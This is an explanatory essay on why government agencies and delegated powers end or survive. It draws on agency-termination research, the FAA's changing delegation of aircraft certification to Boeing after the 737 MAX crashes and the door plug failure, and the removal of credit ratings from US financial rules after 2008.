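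A better method is to divide the number of endings by the number of years in which an agency could have ended. Lewis's data contain 251 endings over 6,550 such agency-years, or about 15 years for each agency. That gives a rate of 3.8% a year, about twelve times Kaufman's.

Some of the remaining difference comes from how the two studies defined an ending. According to Glor, Kaufman counted an organisation as ended only if it and all its components had disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff and some of its tasks carried on elsewhere. Because the studies also differ in sample and period, their totals cannot show how much each difference contributes.

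Counts from other countries vary just as widely. Glor cites research showing that 140 German federal agencies began and only 22 ended between 1949 and 2006. Irish records from 1922 to 2009 show 336 agencies created and 228 ended, but the Irish researchers counted mergers, splits and transfers to local government as endings. The German researchers counted an agency as ended only if it vanished from a directory or changed its name and address at the same time.

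### Where the functions went

Lewis writes that in almost all cases of termination the agency's functions went to new or existing agencies, so most of these endings were not reversals. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining duties. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress closed in the same year, came closer to a reversal because most of its functions ended too.

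An agency can be abolished because the government wants more of what it does. The government abolished four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration as part of a new federal commitment to policing drugs. They count as four terminations in Lewis's data, although the power they had held grew.

The political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood distinguished terminations from successions, in which one organisation replaced another. They recorded 2,245 births, deaths and replacements of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Glor reports that 14% of these events were terminations and 49% were successions, so more than three in four endings were successions. If the same proportions held for Lewis's agencies, the annual risk of ending without a successor would be a little under 1%. This estimate is rough, because Peters and Hogwood also counted small units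 deep inside departments.

Outright closure is even rarer at the top of government. Glor found 24 endings among Norwegian ministries between 1947 and 2010. The government disbanded the ministry in only one case. The other 23 were mergers, splits, absorptions and more complicated reorganisations.

### Which agencies last

Lewis also estimated that an agency's yearly risk of abolition rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. That would raise a 3% risk to about 5%. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when the parties shared control. It more than tripled when one party had created the agency while controlling both branches and the other party later controlled both.

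Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action, whereas Kaufman had found no difference between the two.

In his 2004 article, Lewis asked whether Congress could make agencies last by insulating them from the president. Congress could create an agency by statute, exempt it from the president's power to reorganise the government, exempt it from budget review by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), give its leaders fixed terms, or limit how many of them came from one party. Each of these five protections was associated with a longer agency life. Lewis used a statistical model to estimate how many agencies would survive for 50 years.

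| Feature of the agency | Chance of lasting 50 years with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from OMB budget review | Close to 60% | About 20% |
| Regulates private activity | About 48% | About 25% |
| Leaders serve fixed terms | About 35% | About 25% |

Creation by statute raised an agency's chance of lasting 50 years by 20 to 30 percentage points, and a party-balance rule more than doubled that chance. Agencies run by a commission were less durable than those with a single head, unless they also had fixed terms and party balance.

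Some of these estimates rest on few cases. Only 39 agencies were exempt from ordinary budget review, and only 23 had a party-balance rule. Of the agencies exempt from reorganisation, only the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare ended, so Lewis advises caution about the size of that effect. The 50-year figures also depend heavily on the model, because few agencies in the data had reached that age.

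Lewis argues that insulated agencies last longer because they follow policies closer to what the typical member of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to abolish them. He could not measure the agencies' policies, so he assumed this link. As indirect support, he points out that agencies with fixed terms or party balance lasted longer, even though neither feature makes an agency legally harder to abolish. But fixed terms had the weakest effect of the five features, so they add little to his case.

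### Politicians who learn from failures

Age also affects an agency's chances of survival. An older theory, associated with the economist Anthony Downs, held that the risk of abolition is highest when an agency is new and falls steadily as it builds support among the people it serves. Carpenter and Lewis argued that the risk should rise at first, because politicians need time to find out what they have created.

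In their model, a politician who sets up an agency knows how often the average agency fails, but not how often this one will. It may bungle a task or deliberately act against the politician's wishes. Politicians seldom see either kind of failure. The model treats failures as a Poisson process, which means they occur independently at a steady average rate. If an agency fails λ times a year on average, its chance of exactly k failures in t years is e^(−λt) × (λt)^k ÷ k!.

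By this formula, an agency that fails on average once every five years has a 37% chance of no failures in its first five years, and one that fails twice as often still has a 14% chance.

The politician adds up the losses from every failure and act of defiance, then subtracts the losses an average agency would have caused by the same age. If the excess passes a threshold, the politician abolishes the agency. The threshold is higher than the cost of abolition alone, so the politician can wait for more evidence.

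An agency with a long record free of failures can survive failures that would get a new agency abolished. Suppose the average agency causes losses of 1 a year, and the threshold for abolition is 5 above the expected total. A new agency has two failures in its first two years, each causing losses of 4. Its losses total 8 against an expected 2, an excess of 6, so the politician abolishes it. Another agency has no failures for ten years, then the same two failures in the next two years. Its losses also total 8, but the expected total is now 12, so the politician keeps it.

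The risk of abolition therefore starts near zero, because a new agency has had little time to do damage. It rises as the worst agencies reach the threshold, then falls because the agencies that remain are mostly better. Some agencies never reach the threshold.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this pattern on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones. The risk of abolition peaked at about five years and then declined. A smaller peak appeared at 28 years, but few agencies in the data were that old. The rise and fall remained after they allowed for changes of party in Congress and the White House, which is evidence against the idea that agencies are safe at first only because their founders are still in power. They could not rule out that agencies become more expensive to run as they age and that politicians close them for that reason.

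The model also predicts that governments will abolish fewer agencies when money is short, even though politicians nearly always defend abolition as a way to save money. Closing an agency brings immediate expenses, such as severance pay and concessions to its supporters, and its work often continues elsewhere. When Republicans proposed abolishing the Department of Energy in 1996, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programmes would carry on. She had an interest in saying so, but she could cite a Congressional Budget Office study that had put the savings from an earlier abolition plan at only $3.5 million.

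As predicted, agencies were less likely to end in years with a high deficit. They were also less likely to end when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, but that result was no longer statistically significant when Carpenter and Lewis measured politicians' views by ideology instead of party.

In the model, the politician can only keep the agency or abolish it. In practice, even where abolition is rare, agencies may often face lesser penalties, such as narrowed or suspended powers.

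### Whether poor performance raises the risk

None of these American studies measured how well agencies did their work. Carpenter and Lewis come closest, because in their model politicians abolish agencies in response to failures. They predict that abolition will follow soon after visible failures, but they did not test this, and they suggest testing it with records of scandals, congressional hearings and press reports. A peak in risk at five years is consistent with politicians learning from failures, but it would look much the same if they learned only which agencies had defied them.

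Failure can lead to a public body's abolition. In 1989, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings and loan associations, after a crisis among those lenders. Its regulatory powers went to two new agencies and the restructured Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. But cases like this can't show how often failure leads to abolition, because they exclude failing agencies that survived.

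Lewis's data show how many agencies ended, but not which agencies had performed badly. Suppose that 20 of 100 agencies perform badly, and the government abolishes 6 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80. Poor performance then raises the risk of abolition from 5% to 30%, but a researcher who knows only that 10 of the 100 ended can calculate neither figure. The data also do not separate agencies that politicians closed in anger from those that had finished their work or grown into something larger.

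Politicians who agree that an agency has failed may still disagree about whether to abolish it. In the early 1950s, congressional investigations convinced both parties that outsiders had improperly influenced lending by the federal Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Lewis recounts that Democrats wanted to put it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it. Politicians may also punish an agency for work they dislike. The Eisenhower administration closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics after the bureau had upset members of Congress, in part with its cotton price forecasts.

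The German research that Glor cites did find a link between abolition and the public's perception that an agency had failed, but it covered only 22 endings. An agency's reputation can also differ from its results. Results can mislead too, since a government that abolished the bodies with the most failures might close those with the hardest jobs. *Not With A Bang, But A Whimper*, a study of 1,000 Texas school districts, found more failures in organisations with several goals and more difficult tasks.

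In the most direct test, *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), Oliver James and colleagues followed Britain's executive agencies, which carry out government work at some distance from ministers, from 1989 to 2012. The agencies had performance targets, so the researchers could compare each one's results with whether it survived. Agencies that did worse against their targets were no more likely to be closed. Ministers were more inclined to close agencies that earlier ministers had created.

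Vetoes in the legislature probably do not explain this result, because a British government can generally close an executive agency without passing a law. The targets are an imperfect measure of performance. An agency whose targets were easy, or missed the most important part of its work, could meet them all and still perform badly. In that case, ministers may have reacted to failures that the targets did not measure.

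## Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft

Boeing's certifying unit is a well-documented case of what happens to a single power inside an organisation that survives, which counts of abolished agencies do not cover. Official inquiries have criticised the unit's lack of independence since 2020, and the FAA has penalised Boeing for pressuring the unit's members. The FAA also took away the unit's power to issue certain certificates, for almost seven years in one case, and then gave it back, but it never withdrew the unit's entire authorisation.

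### Boeing's employees, the FAA's representatives

Boeing does its certification work under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a scheme the FAA expanded to its present form in 2005. The FAA authorises a company (the holder), and a group of the company's employees (the unit) does the delegated work. Boeing has been a holder since 2009. By early 2024 its unit had more than 1,000 members, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a report by an expert panel that Congress required the agency to convene.

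Boeing pays the unit's members, but a member performing a delegated task represents the head of the FAA and is legally distinct from the company. Boeing must give members enough authority to do the work and must protect them from interference. A member who finds that an aircraft does not meet the rules must refuse to approve it, even if that delays a delivery Boeing has promised to an airline.

The FAA has granted Boeing four kinds of authority, for new designs, design modifications, production, and major repairs and alterations. Some unit members are engineers who approve designs and witness tests. Others inspect parts and aircraft to check that they match the approved design.

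Approving a design and certifying a finished aircraft are separate steps. A type certificate confirms that a design meets the safety rules, and the manufacturer may then build hundreds of aircraft to that design. An airworthiness certificate, issued at the end of production, confirms that one aircraft is safe to fly. A design mistake affects every aircraft of that type, while a production mistake may affect only one.

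### How the 737 MAX won approval

The FAA approved the design of the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, according to *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, a Fierce Sensors article about a 2021 government audit. The delegated work covered some of the riskiest parts of the aircraft, including the flight controls and, with them, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

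MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Investigators identified MCAS as a contributor to both crashes.

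After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*Final Committee Report*, 2020). They attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate.

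Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification followed the rules. The Democratic staff accepted that this might be true and concluded that the rules were at fault, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed within five months. The committee's senior Republicans, Sam Graves and Garret Graves, also thought the FAA had followed its process. In a statement that AJOT published, they blamed assumptions that the FAA and Boeing would now have to re-examine. Neither party said that Boeing had taken a power it did not have.

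The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that Boeing had not given the FAA's certification engineers documents about changes to the flight-control system, Courthouse News reported in 2020. The FAA's flight-test staff did know about the changes. In a 2021 audit, the inspector general's office found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's certification unit did not ensure its members were independent enough.

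In testimony to Congress published by the Department of Transportation, the FAA defended delegation by saying that it identifies all the safety standards for a new project, makes all the key decisions and concentrates on the areas of highest risk. Concentrating on the highest risks is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it requires the regulator to know where those risks are. The FAA did not fully understand what MCAS could do, so it could not judge how closely to examine the system.

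### What the FAA took back

In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. An earlier ban would probably not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS was part of the approved design. An inspector who checks a finished aircraft against its design will pass it if the two match, even if the design is flawed.

The FAA also took back some of the design work. It re-approved the MAX on 18 November 2020 after making the findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them, according to HSToday. But Senate Commerce Committee staff, in an investigation ordered by the committee's Republican chairman, concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. If they were right, the FAA had regained the formal authority to decide but did not fully control the evidence.

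Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The act kept the ODA scheme but limited what the FAA could delegate on critical design features. It ordered the FAA to require safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards, at major manufacturers. It allowed higher penalties for companies that pressured unit members. It also told the FAA to develop its own expertise in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, which would make the agency less reliant on Boeing in one of the areas where the MAX's certification had failed.

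Two months later, Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle two cases in which the FAA had accused it of pressuring or interfering with unit members. The FAA also imposed $5.4 million in penalties because the company had missed targets set in a 2015 settlement.

In 2022 the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for a second aircraft, the 787, because of production quality problems. Withdrawing Boeing's power to issue them suited the problem better than it had in 2019, because a final inspection can catch some production faults.

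| Period | Who issued 737 MAX certificates | Who issued 787 certificates | Boeing's general authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2019 | Boeing | Boeing | In force |
| 2019 to 2022 | FAA | Boeing | In force |
| 2022 to 28 September 2025 | FAA | FAA | In force, with a three-year renewal from 1 June 2025 |
| 29 September 2025 to 19 July 2026 | FAA and Boeing in alternating weeks, with Boeing covering only some aircraft | FAA and Boeing in alternating weeks, with Boeing covering only some aircraft | In force |
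| From 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing | In force |

Boeing lost final sign-off on two of its aircraft models, and the FAA narrowed some of the unit's design work, but most of the delegation continued. Throughout these years, members of the unit could still approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts for the FAA.

### The door plug and the expert panel

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused door opening) came off a 737 MAX 9 shortly after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). The FAA grounded 171 aircraft until they were inspected, and limited MAX production to 38 a month.

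Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) gives the door plug failure as the reason Boeing lost the power to issue certificates, but the FAA dates the withdrawals to 2019 and 2022. The FAA was therefore already issuing the MAX's certificates itself when the plug failed, and its final check had apparently also failed to catch the missing bolts. An inspector who sees an aircraft only at the end of production may be unable to see the relevant part because others already cover it.

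The expert panel published its report the following month. The 2020 act had ordered the review, and the panel had started work in March 2023, so the report was not a response to the door plug failure. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, studied seven employee surveys and conducted over 250 interviews.

By then, Boeing had separated the unit's management from its design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to hear unit members' concerns. The FAA's expert panel found that the new structure reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some engineers said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still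 reported to the old ones.

The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its reforms had worked. Boeing supplied none, so the panel could not tell how much difference the reforms had made.

The panel also criticised the FAA. FAA staff described cases in which their managers, without consulting the unit member or the FAA's oversight team, had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both. Even a unit member who resisted pressure from Boeing could be overruled by FAA managers in this way.

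The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, gave the company 90 days to produce an action plan instead of the panel's six months. In remarks from her office, Senator Maria Cantwell called the continuing interference "unacceptable" and said she expected the FAA to support unit members who raised safety problems.

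The FAA later found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already concluded that the aircraft did not meet the standards. This happened between September 2023 and February 2024, when Boeing did not have the power to issue the MAX's final certificates. Withdrawing that power had evidently not removed the commercial pressure on the unit's other work.

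In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. In September it proposed a fine of $3.1 million, the legal maximum, for hundreds of quality violations and for the pressure on the unit member. That month it also announced that Boeing could start issuing airworthiness certificates again.

### The alternating-week trial

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own over the previous eight months. Boeing regained the power in full on 20 July.

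The trial was a better basis for a decision than a promise from Boeing that it had improved. The same factories were building aircraft in the weeks when Boeing inspected and the weeks when the FAA did, so a large difference in the results would probably have come from the inspectors. If Boeing's inspectors had been ignoring faults that the FAA's would have recorded, they should have recorded fewer faults in their weeks.

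The comparison could detect differences more easily for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose each side certified 150 aircraft during the trial, and the FAA's inspectors recorded an average of ten minor faults per aircraft, or about 1,500 in total. If Boeing's inspectors had recorded 10% fewer, chance would be an unlikely explanation, so the trial would probably have exposed the difference.

The two checks are harder to compare on rare, dangerous faults. Suppose that inspectors missed one such fault in every 200 aircraft during the FAA's weeks and one in every 100 during Boeing's. There would be a 47% chance that none of the FAA's 150 aircraft had a dangerous fault, and a 22% chance that none of Boeing's 150 did. Even if every dangerous fault were later found, finding none in either group would therefore be weak evidence that the two checks were equally good at catching them.

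In its announcement, the FAA also left out the details an outsider would need to check its conclusion. It did not give the number of aircraft or findings, define a finding, or explain how closely the two sets of results had to match. Nor did it say whether its inspectors had rechecked aircraft that Boeing had approved, which would have been a much stronger test than comparing the faults each side chose to record.

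Boeing also knew which weeks it would certify aircraft itself and that the FAA would compare the results, which gave it a strong reason to be careful. A company in that position could hold back an aircraft with problems until the regulator's week. There is no evidence that Boeing did this, but the FAA could have ruled it out by choosing at random, just before the final inspection, whether Boeing or the FAA would certify each aircraft.

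The trial covered only the final stage of production, so it did not test whether the unit's engineers would now recognise another MCAS or refuse to approve it under pressure. The FAA has treated design separately. On 3 August 2026, two weeks after Boeing regained the power to issue certificates, the FAA approved the design of another model, the MAX-7, and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, human factors and other safety-critical areas (FAA, 2026).

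### Earned trust or dependence

Boeing may have got its power back because it improved its production, as the FAA maintains, or because the FAA needed Boeing's staff too much to keep doing the work itself.

For airworthiness certificates, the record since 2019 better supports the first explanation. The FAA issued the MAX's certificates alone for about six years and the 787's for about three, so it was evidently able to do the work. It then returned the power to Boeing in stages, with a trial in between that it could have stopped if the results had been bad. If the FAA had returned the power only because it lacked inspectors, it would have had less reason to wait.

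The FAA still had a reason to return the final check to Boeing. When it announced the trial, the agency said the change would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends in production quality (FAA, 2025). The door plug accident supports this argument, because an inspector on the production line might have seen the missing bolts. If inspectors are more useful there, returning the final check could improve safety even if Boeing does it slightly worse than the FAA.

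The FAA did not say how many inspectors the change would free. If each final check took ten working days of an inspector's time, checking 38 MAX aircraft a month would occupy 19 inspectors who each work 20 days a month. The FAA capped production at that rate until October 2025, soon after the trial began. At 50 aircraft a month, the agency would need 25 inspectors for the MAX alone.

Taking over the rest of the unit's work would be a much larger task. Elwell's 2019 estimate of $1.8 billion for 10,000 employees is $180,000 each, so replacing the unit's 1,000 members would cost about $180 million a year. The cost might be lower, because some members also do other work for Boeing. The FAA would also have trouble finding people with the right experience. The expert panel heard that experienced staff were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA office that oversees it, and that replacements took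 a long time to train. The inspector general had already found in 2021 that the FAA was struggling with limited engineering resources, according to a Bloomberg report that airfreight.news carried.

Dependence therefore better explains why the FAA never withdrew the general authorisation. The 2021 settlement and the 2024 panel report both contained evidence of pressure on unit members, yet the agency renewed the authorisation in May 2025. It could legally have refused, but it had no one ready to take over the unit's work. The FAA might reply that the panel also found real improvements and recommended reforming the unit, not closing it. That is a reasonable case for renewal, but a regulator with a capable replacement for the unit could have demanded proof that the reforms worked before agreeing to three more years.

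The MAX-7 complicates this explanation, because the FAA evidently had enough experts to do or directly review much of the riskiest design work on one aircraft. The review took almost a decade, but much of that time went to solving technical problems and changing the design, so the delay does not show how long the FAA would need to do such work without delegation. The case does suggest that the agency can take back part of the design work without taking back all of it.

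Critics also doubt that the FAA's other penalties have much effect. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate investigation of the door plug accident, said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. He was responding to news in September 2026 that Boeing had paid the $3.1 million fine in January, and he was criticizing the fine, not the return of the certificates. The FAA replied only that it had imposed the maximum the law allowed.

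If Blumenthal is right, the power to suspend Boeing's issuing of certificates is more useful to the FAA than the power to fine. Boeing wants to raise production and deliveries, and it has more control over its schedule when its own staff can issue the final certificate. The FAA has taken over this job for years before, so it could credibly threaten to do so again. Threatening to withdraw the whole authorisation would be much less credible.

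The inspector general is now examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the airliners.de article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. Auditors with access to the trial's records could check whether the findings from Boeing's weeks and the FAA's weeks were as similar as the FAA reported.

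## Credit rating agencies and financial regulation

The FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation when nobody else was ready to do the work. The US Congress did the opposite with credit ratings, which are private companies' grades of how likely borrowers are to repay bonds and other debts. In 2010 it ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules and left each regulator to find a replacement. The regulators had rewritten most of those rules by 2016. But the three largest rating agencies still accounted for 94% of outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, and state insurance regulators and large investors kept relying on them.

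### How private ratings gained legal force

Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance* traces the official use of ratings to the years after the 1929 stock market crash. In 1936 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to account differently for "speculative" and "investment grade" bonds. It defined investment grade by referring to rating companies' published manuals.

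Few other rules mentioned ratings until 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revised its rules on how much capital securities dealers must hold. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before customers and lenders do. Under the new rules, a dealer's capital requirement depended partly on ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or recognised agency for short.

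The SEC never defined "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Its staff decided that S&P, Moody's and Fitch qualified because their ratings were used nationally, and the SEC had added four more agencies by 2000. The Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up the approach as "we know it when we see it". The SEC began formally registering rating agencies only after Congress passed a law on them in 2006.

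Other regulators copied the SEC's use of ratings. By 1997 more than 1,000 securities regulations referred to recognised agencies, and rules on banking, property and pensions contained another 1,200 references. Some of these rules set capital requirements and others limited which assets a firm could buy. The SEC had wanted a "reasonably objective" standard, which is a legitimate reason to delegate. Mollengarden suggests that ratings may also have appealed to regulators and investors because relying on them relieved both groups of responsibility.

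Bank capital rules give each type of asset a risk weight. Suppose a security's weight depends on its rating, and a bank must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A rating that lowers the weight of a $100 security from 100% to 20% would then reduce the capital required for it from $8 to $1.60.

| Rating of a $1 billion holding | Risk weight | Capital the bank must hold |
|---|---|---|
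| Top grade | 20% | $16 million |
| Lower grade | 100% | $80 million |

A bank with $80 million of capital could hold $5 billion of the top-grade securities but only $1 billion of the others. If a rating agency downgraded a $1 billion holding, the bank would have to find another $64 million of capital or sell. Other banks with the same securities would face the same choice on the same day, and their sales would push the price down further.

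### Who pays for a rating

The companies and governments that borrow money, known as issuers, usually pay for their own ratings. Mollengarden cites a 2006 estimate that issuers' fees made up about 90% of rating agencies' revenue.

Suppose a bank packages $1 billion of mortgages into securities. Investors will accept 5% interest on the part with a top rating, but want 7% on the rest. One agency would give 80% of the securities its top rating, and a more generous one would give it to 85%. Hiring the generous agency saves the bank 2% interest on the extra $50 million of top-rated securities, or $1 million a year. The stricter agency loses its fee, and investors never see its opinion.

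Regulation weakened the usual defence of this arrangement, which is that an agency needs a good reputation because issuers will not pay for ratings that investors ignore. Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, explained in 1995 that once a rule required a rating, issuers were paying for "a license from a government" rather than for credibility with investors. An investor who needs a high rating to satisfy a rule may want one even while doubting that it is right.

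*Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation* (Soroushian 2016), a review for the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, describes two studies that support McGuire. In one, Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan examined DBRS, a smaller agency. After the SEC recognised DBRS in 2003, securities rose in value if DBRS had rated them higher than its competitors had and the higher rating eased a regulatory requirement. DBRS's analysts presumably knew no more than before, so investors were apparently paying for the regulatory relief.

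Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace studied a 2002 rule change that reduced the capital banks had to hold against highly rated securities backed by commercial mortgages. The prices of those securities rose relative to similar corporate bonds, while lower-rated ones did not react similarly. Rating agencies also upgraded commercial mortgage securities much faster than comparable residential ones, whose capital rules had not changed. An improving commercial property market could explain some of the upgrades, but it would probably have helped the lower-rated securities too.

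### The failure of 2007 and 2008

Ratings were essential to the market in mortgage securities because many investors could not buy unrated ones, by law or under their own policies. Banks divided each pool of mortgages into slices, and the lower slices took the first losses. In a $1 billion pool, for example, the lower slices might absorb the first $200 million of losses. If 10% of borrowers defaulted and lenders recovered 60% of each defaulted loan, the pool would lose $40 million and the top slice would lose nothing.

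But the same fall in house prices that causes more defaults also reduces what a lender can recover from each one. If 45% of borrowers defaulted and lenders recovered only half of each loan, the pool would lose $225 million, and the top slice would bear $25 million of that. An agency whose model underestimated how many borrowers would default together could therefore give a high rating to an unsafe slice.

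The agencies' models underestimated defaults, and a study that Soroushian cites found that rating standards for securities containing riskier mortgages also declined from early 2005 to mid-2007. In July 2007 the agencies began downgrading mortgage securities on an unprecedented scale, cutting some from high investment grade to junk within a short time, and holders rushed to sell. A US Senate report later called the mass downgrades the immediate trigger of the financial crisis.

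Banks had also used another company's rating to reduce their own capital requirements. In the earlier example, a bank with $1 billion of lower-grade securities could insure them with a top-rated company and hold $16 million of capital instead of $80 million. The insurer American International Group (AIG) reported in its 2007 accounts that it had sold $379 billion of such protection for "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". When the mortgage securities collapsed, the agencies downgraded AIG as well, and the government rescued it before its rating fell to junk.

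### Section 939A and the replacements

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, required every federal regulator to review its rules, remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings", and substitute a standard it considered appropriate. A companion section removed ratings from several statutes. Politicians of both parties supported the change. The rating agencies lost a legal power, but Congress did not forbid anyone to issue or buy ratings.

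Mollengarden objects that Congress identified the problem as too much reliance on ratings but then required that there be none. Later in 2010, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, asked countries to remove references to ratings only "wherever possible". The SEC's earlier experience suggests why Congress might have wanted a stricter order. In 2003 the SEC asked the industry whether it should stop using ratings. Most respondents wanted it to identify an alternative first, but it saw none and did nothing. A law with an exception for difficult cases could have led to the same inaction.

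The work took much longer than the one year Congress had allowed for the review. The OCC issued its new definition of a creditworthy security in June 2012, and the main bank capital rules followed in October 2013. The SEC did not finish its rule for money market funds, which hold short-term debt, until September 2015, more than five years after the act.

Some regulators deleted the reference to credit ratings. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had allowed brokers to keep customers' money in a foreign bank that had either more than $1 billion of capital or a rating in one of the top two categories. It dropped the rating option and kept the capital test. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency instead replaced "investment grade" in one rule with an "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments". A borrower meets this standard if its risk of default is low and full repayment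 is expected. Mollengarden finds this close to a tautology.

Soroushian's review groups the replacements into definitions, regulators' own formulas and classifications by outside bodies, and each has its own weakness.

| What the rule governs | What regulators use now | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which securities banks may buy | A written definition of creditworthiness | Banks judge their own holdings and gain by overstating their quality |
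| Banks' capital for mortgage and other structured securities | Formulas supplied by regulators | The main formula reacts only after borrowers miss payments |
| Banks' capital for foreign government debt | Country risk classifications from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | The OECD warns that they do not measure the risk of a government defaulting |
| Insurers' capital for mortgage securities | Models run by an asset manager | The manager's other business could benefit from what it learns |
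| Insurers' capital for most other bonds | Credit ratings, as before | The conflict of interest remains |

The rating agencies therefore lost some powers outright, lost others to new agents and kept the rest. Even where a definition applies, a bank may consult ratings, but it must justify using them.

The case for the reform is strongest in the capital rules for banks' mortgage securities. The main formula uses the risk weights of the underlying loans, the share of those loans at least 90 days overdue, and the order in which the bank's slice of the security takes losses. A generous rating can no longer reduce the capital a bank needs, so regulators have removed the incentive McGuire described from the market where it did the most harm. They also set a minimum risk weight of 20% and required each bank to use one method for all such holdings, which limits its freedom to pick whichever result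 is lower.

The formula may still measure risk badly. If unemployment doubled in the borrowers' towns, the formula would require no extra capital until some borrowers had fallen 90 days behind on their payments. Soroushian suggests adding local unemployment and house prices to the formula, which could give an earlier warning.

The case for the reform is weaker for the corporate bonds that banks hold. The earlier international rules used ratings to sort these bonds into four levels of risk, but the new US rules put them all in one. A bank now needs the same capital for a very safe company's bond as for a much riskier one that pays more interest, so it has a reason to buy the riskier bond.

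### Where reliance survived

Section 939A applies to federal regulators, but the states regulate insurance. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), had already hired the asset manager PIMCO in 2009 to model insurers' residential mortgage securities. It hired BlackRock in 2010 to model the commercial ones, and BlackRock took over both in 2015. For most other bonds, the NAIC still uses ratings where they exist, although state regulators can ask its analysts to review a doubtful case.

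Insurers now use many private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer or to chosen investors. Private letter ratings made up 25% of the securities filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2023 and 42% in 2024, according to the SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), a trade association's research note. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments.

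Outsiders cannot easily check a private rating against what later happens to the loan. KBRA, one of the main suppliers, defends its work in *Private and Public Ratings* by reporting that its private ratings are about as stable as its public ones. But a rating that is too high can stay unchanged for years, so stability is weak evidence of accuracy.

Investors also write ratings into their own rules. CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes, according to an opinion article in Open Banker. The SEC recognised ten agencies at the end of 2024. KBRA, a competing agency with an interest in the complaint, attributes the older agencies' advantage in corporate ratings partly to conventions about which bonds may enter a market index. Neither practice depends on a federal rule, so section 939A could not end either.

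Abroad, the words "wherever possible" let regulators keep ratings where they had no suitable alternative. Mollengarden describes the European Union's approach as more pragmatic and experimental than the American one.

The largest agencies' share of the market has changed little. The SEC (2025) reports that S&P, Moody's and Fitch issued 94.15% of all ratings outstanding at the end of 2023, down from 98.8% in 2007. These totals somewhat overstate their dominance, because more than three-quarters of ratings are for government debt, where the three have almost the whole market. Excluding government debt, their share works out to about 79% from the same figures. They had 67% of ratings for asset-backed securities, which include mortgage securities, and 59% of those for insurance companies.

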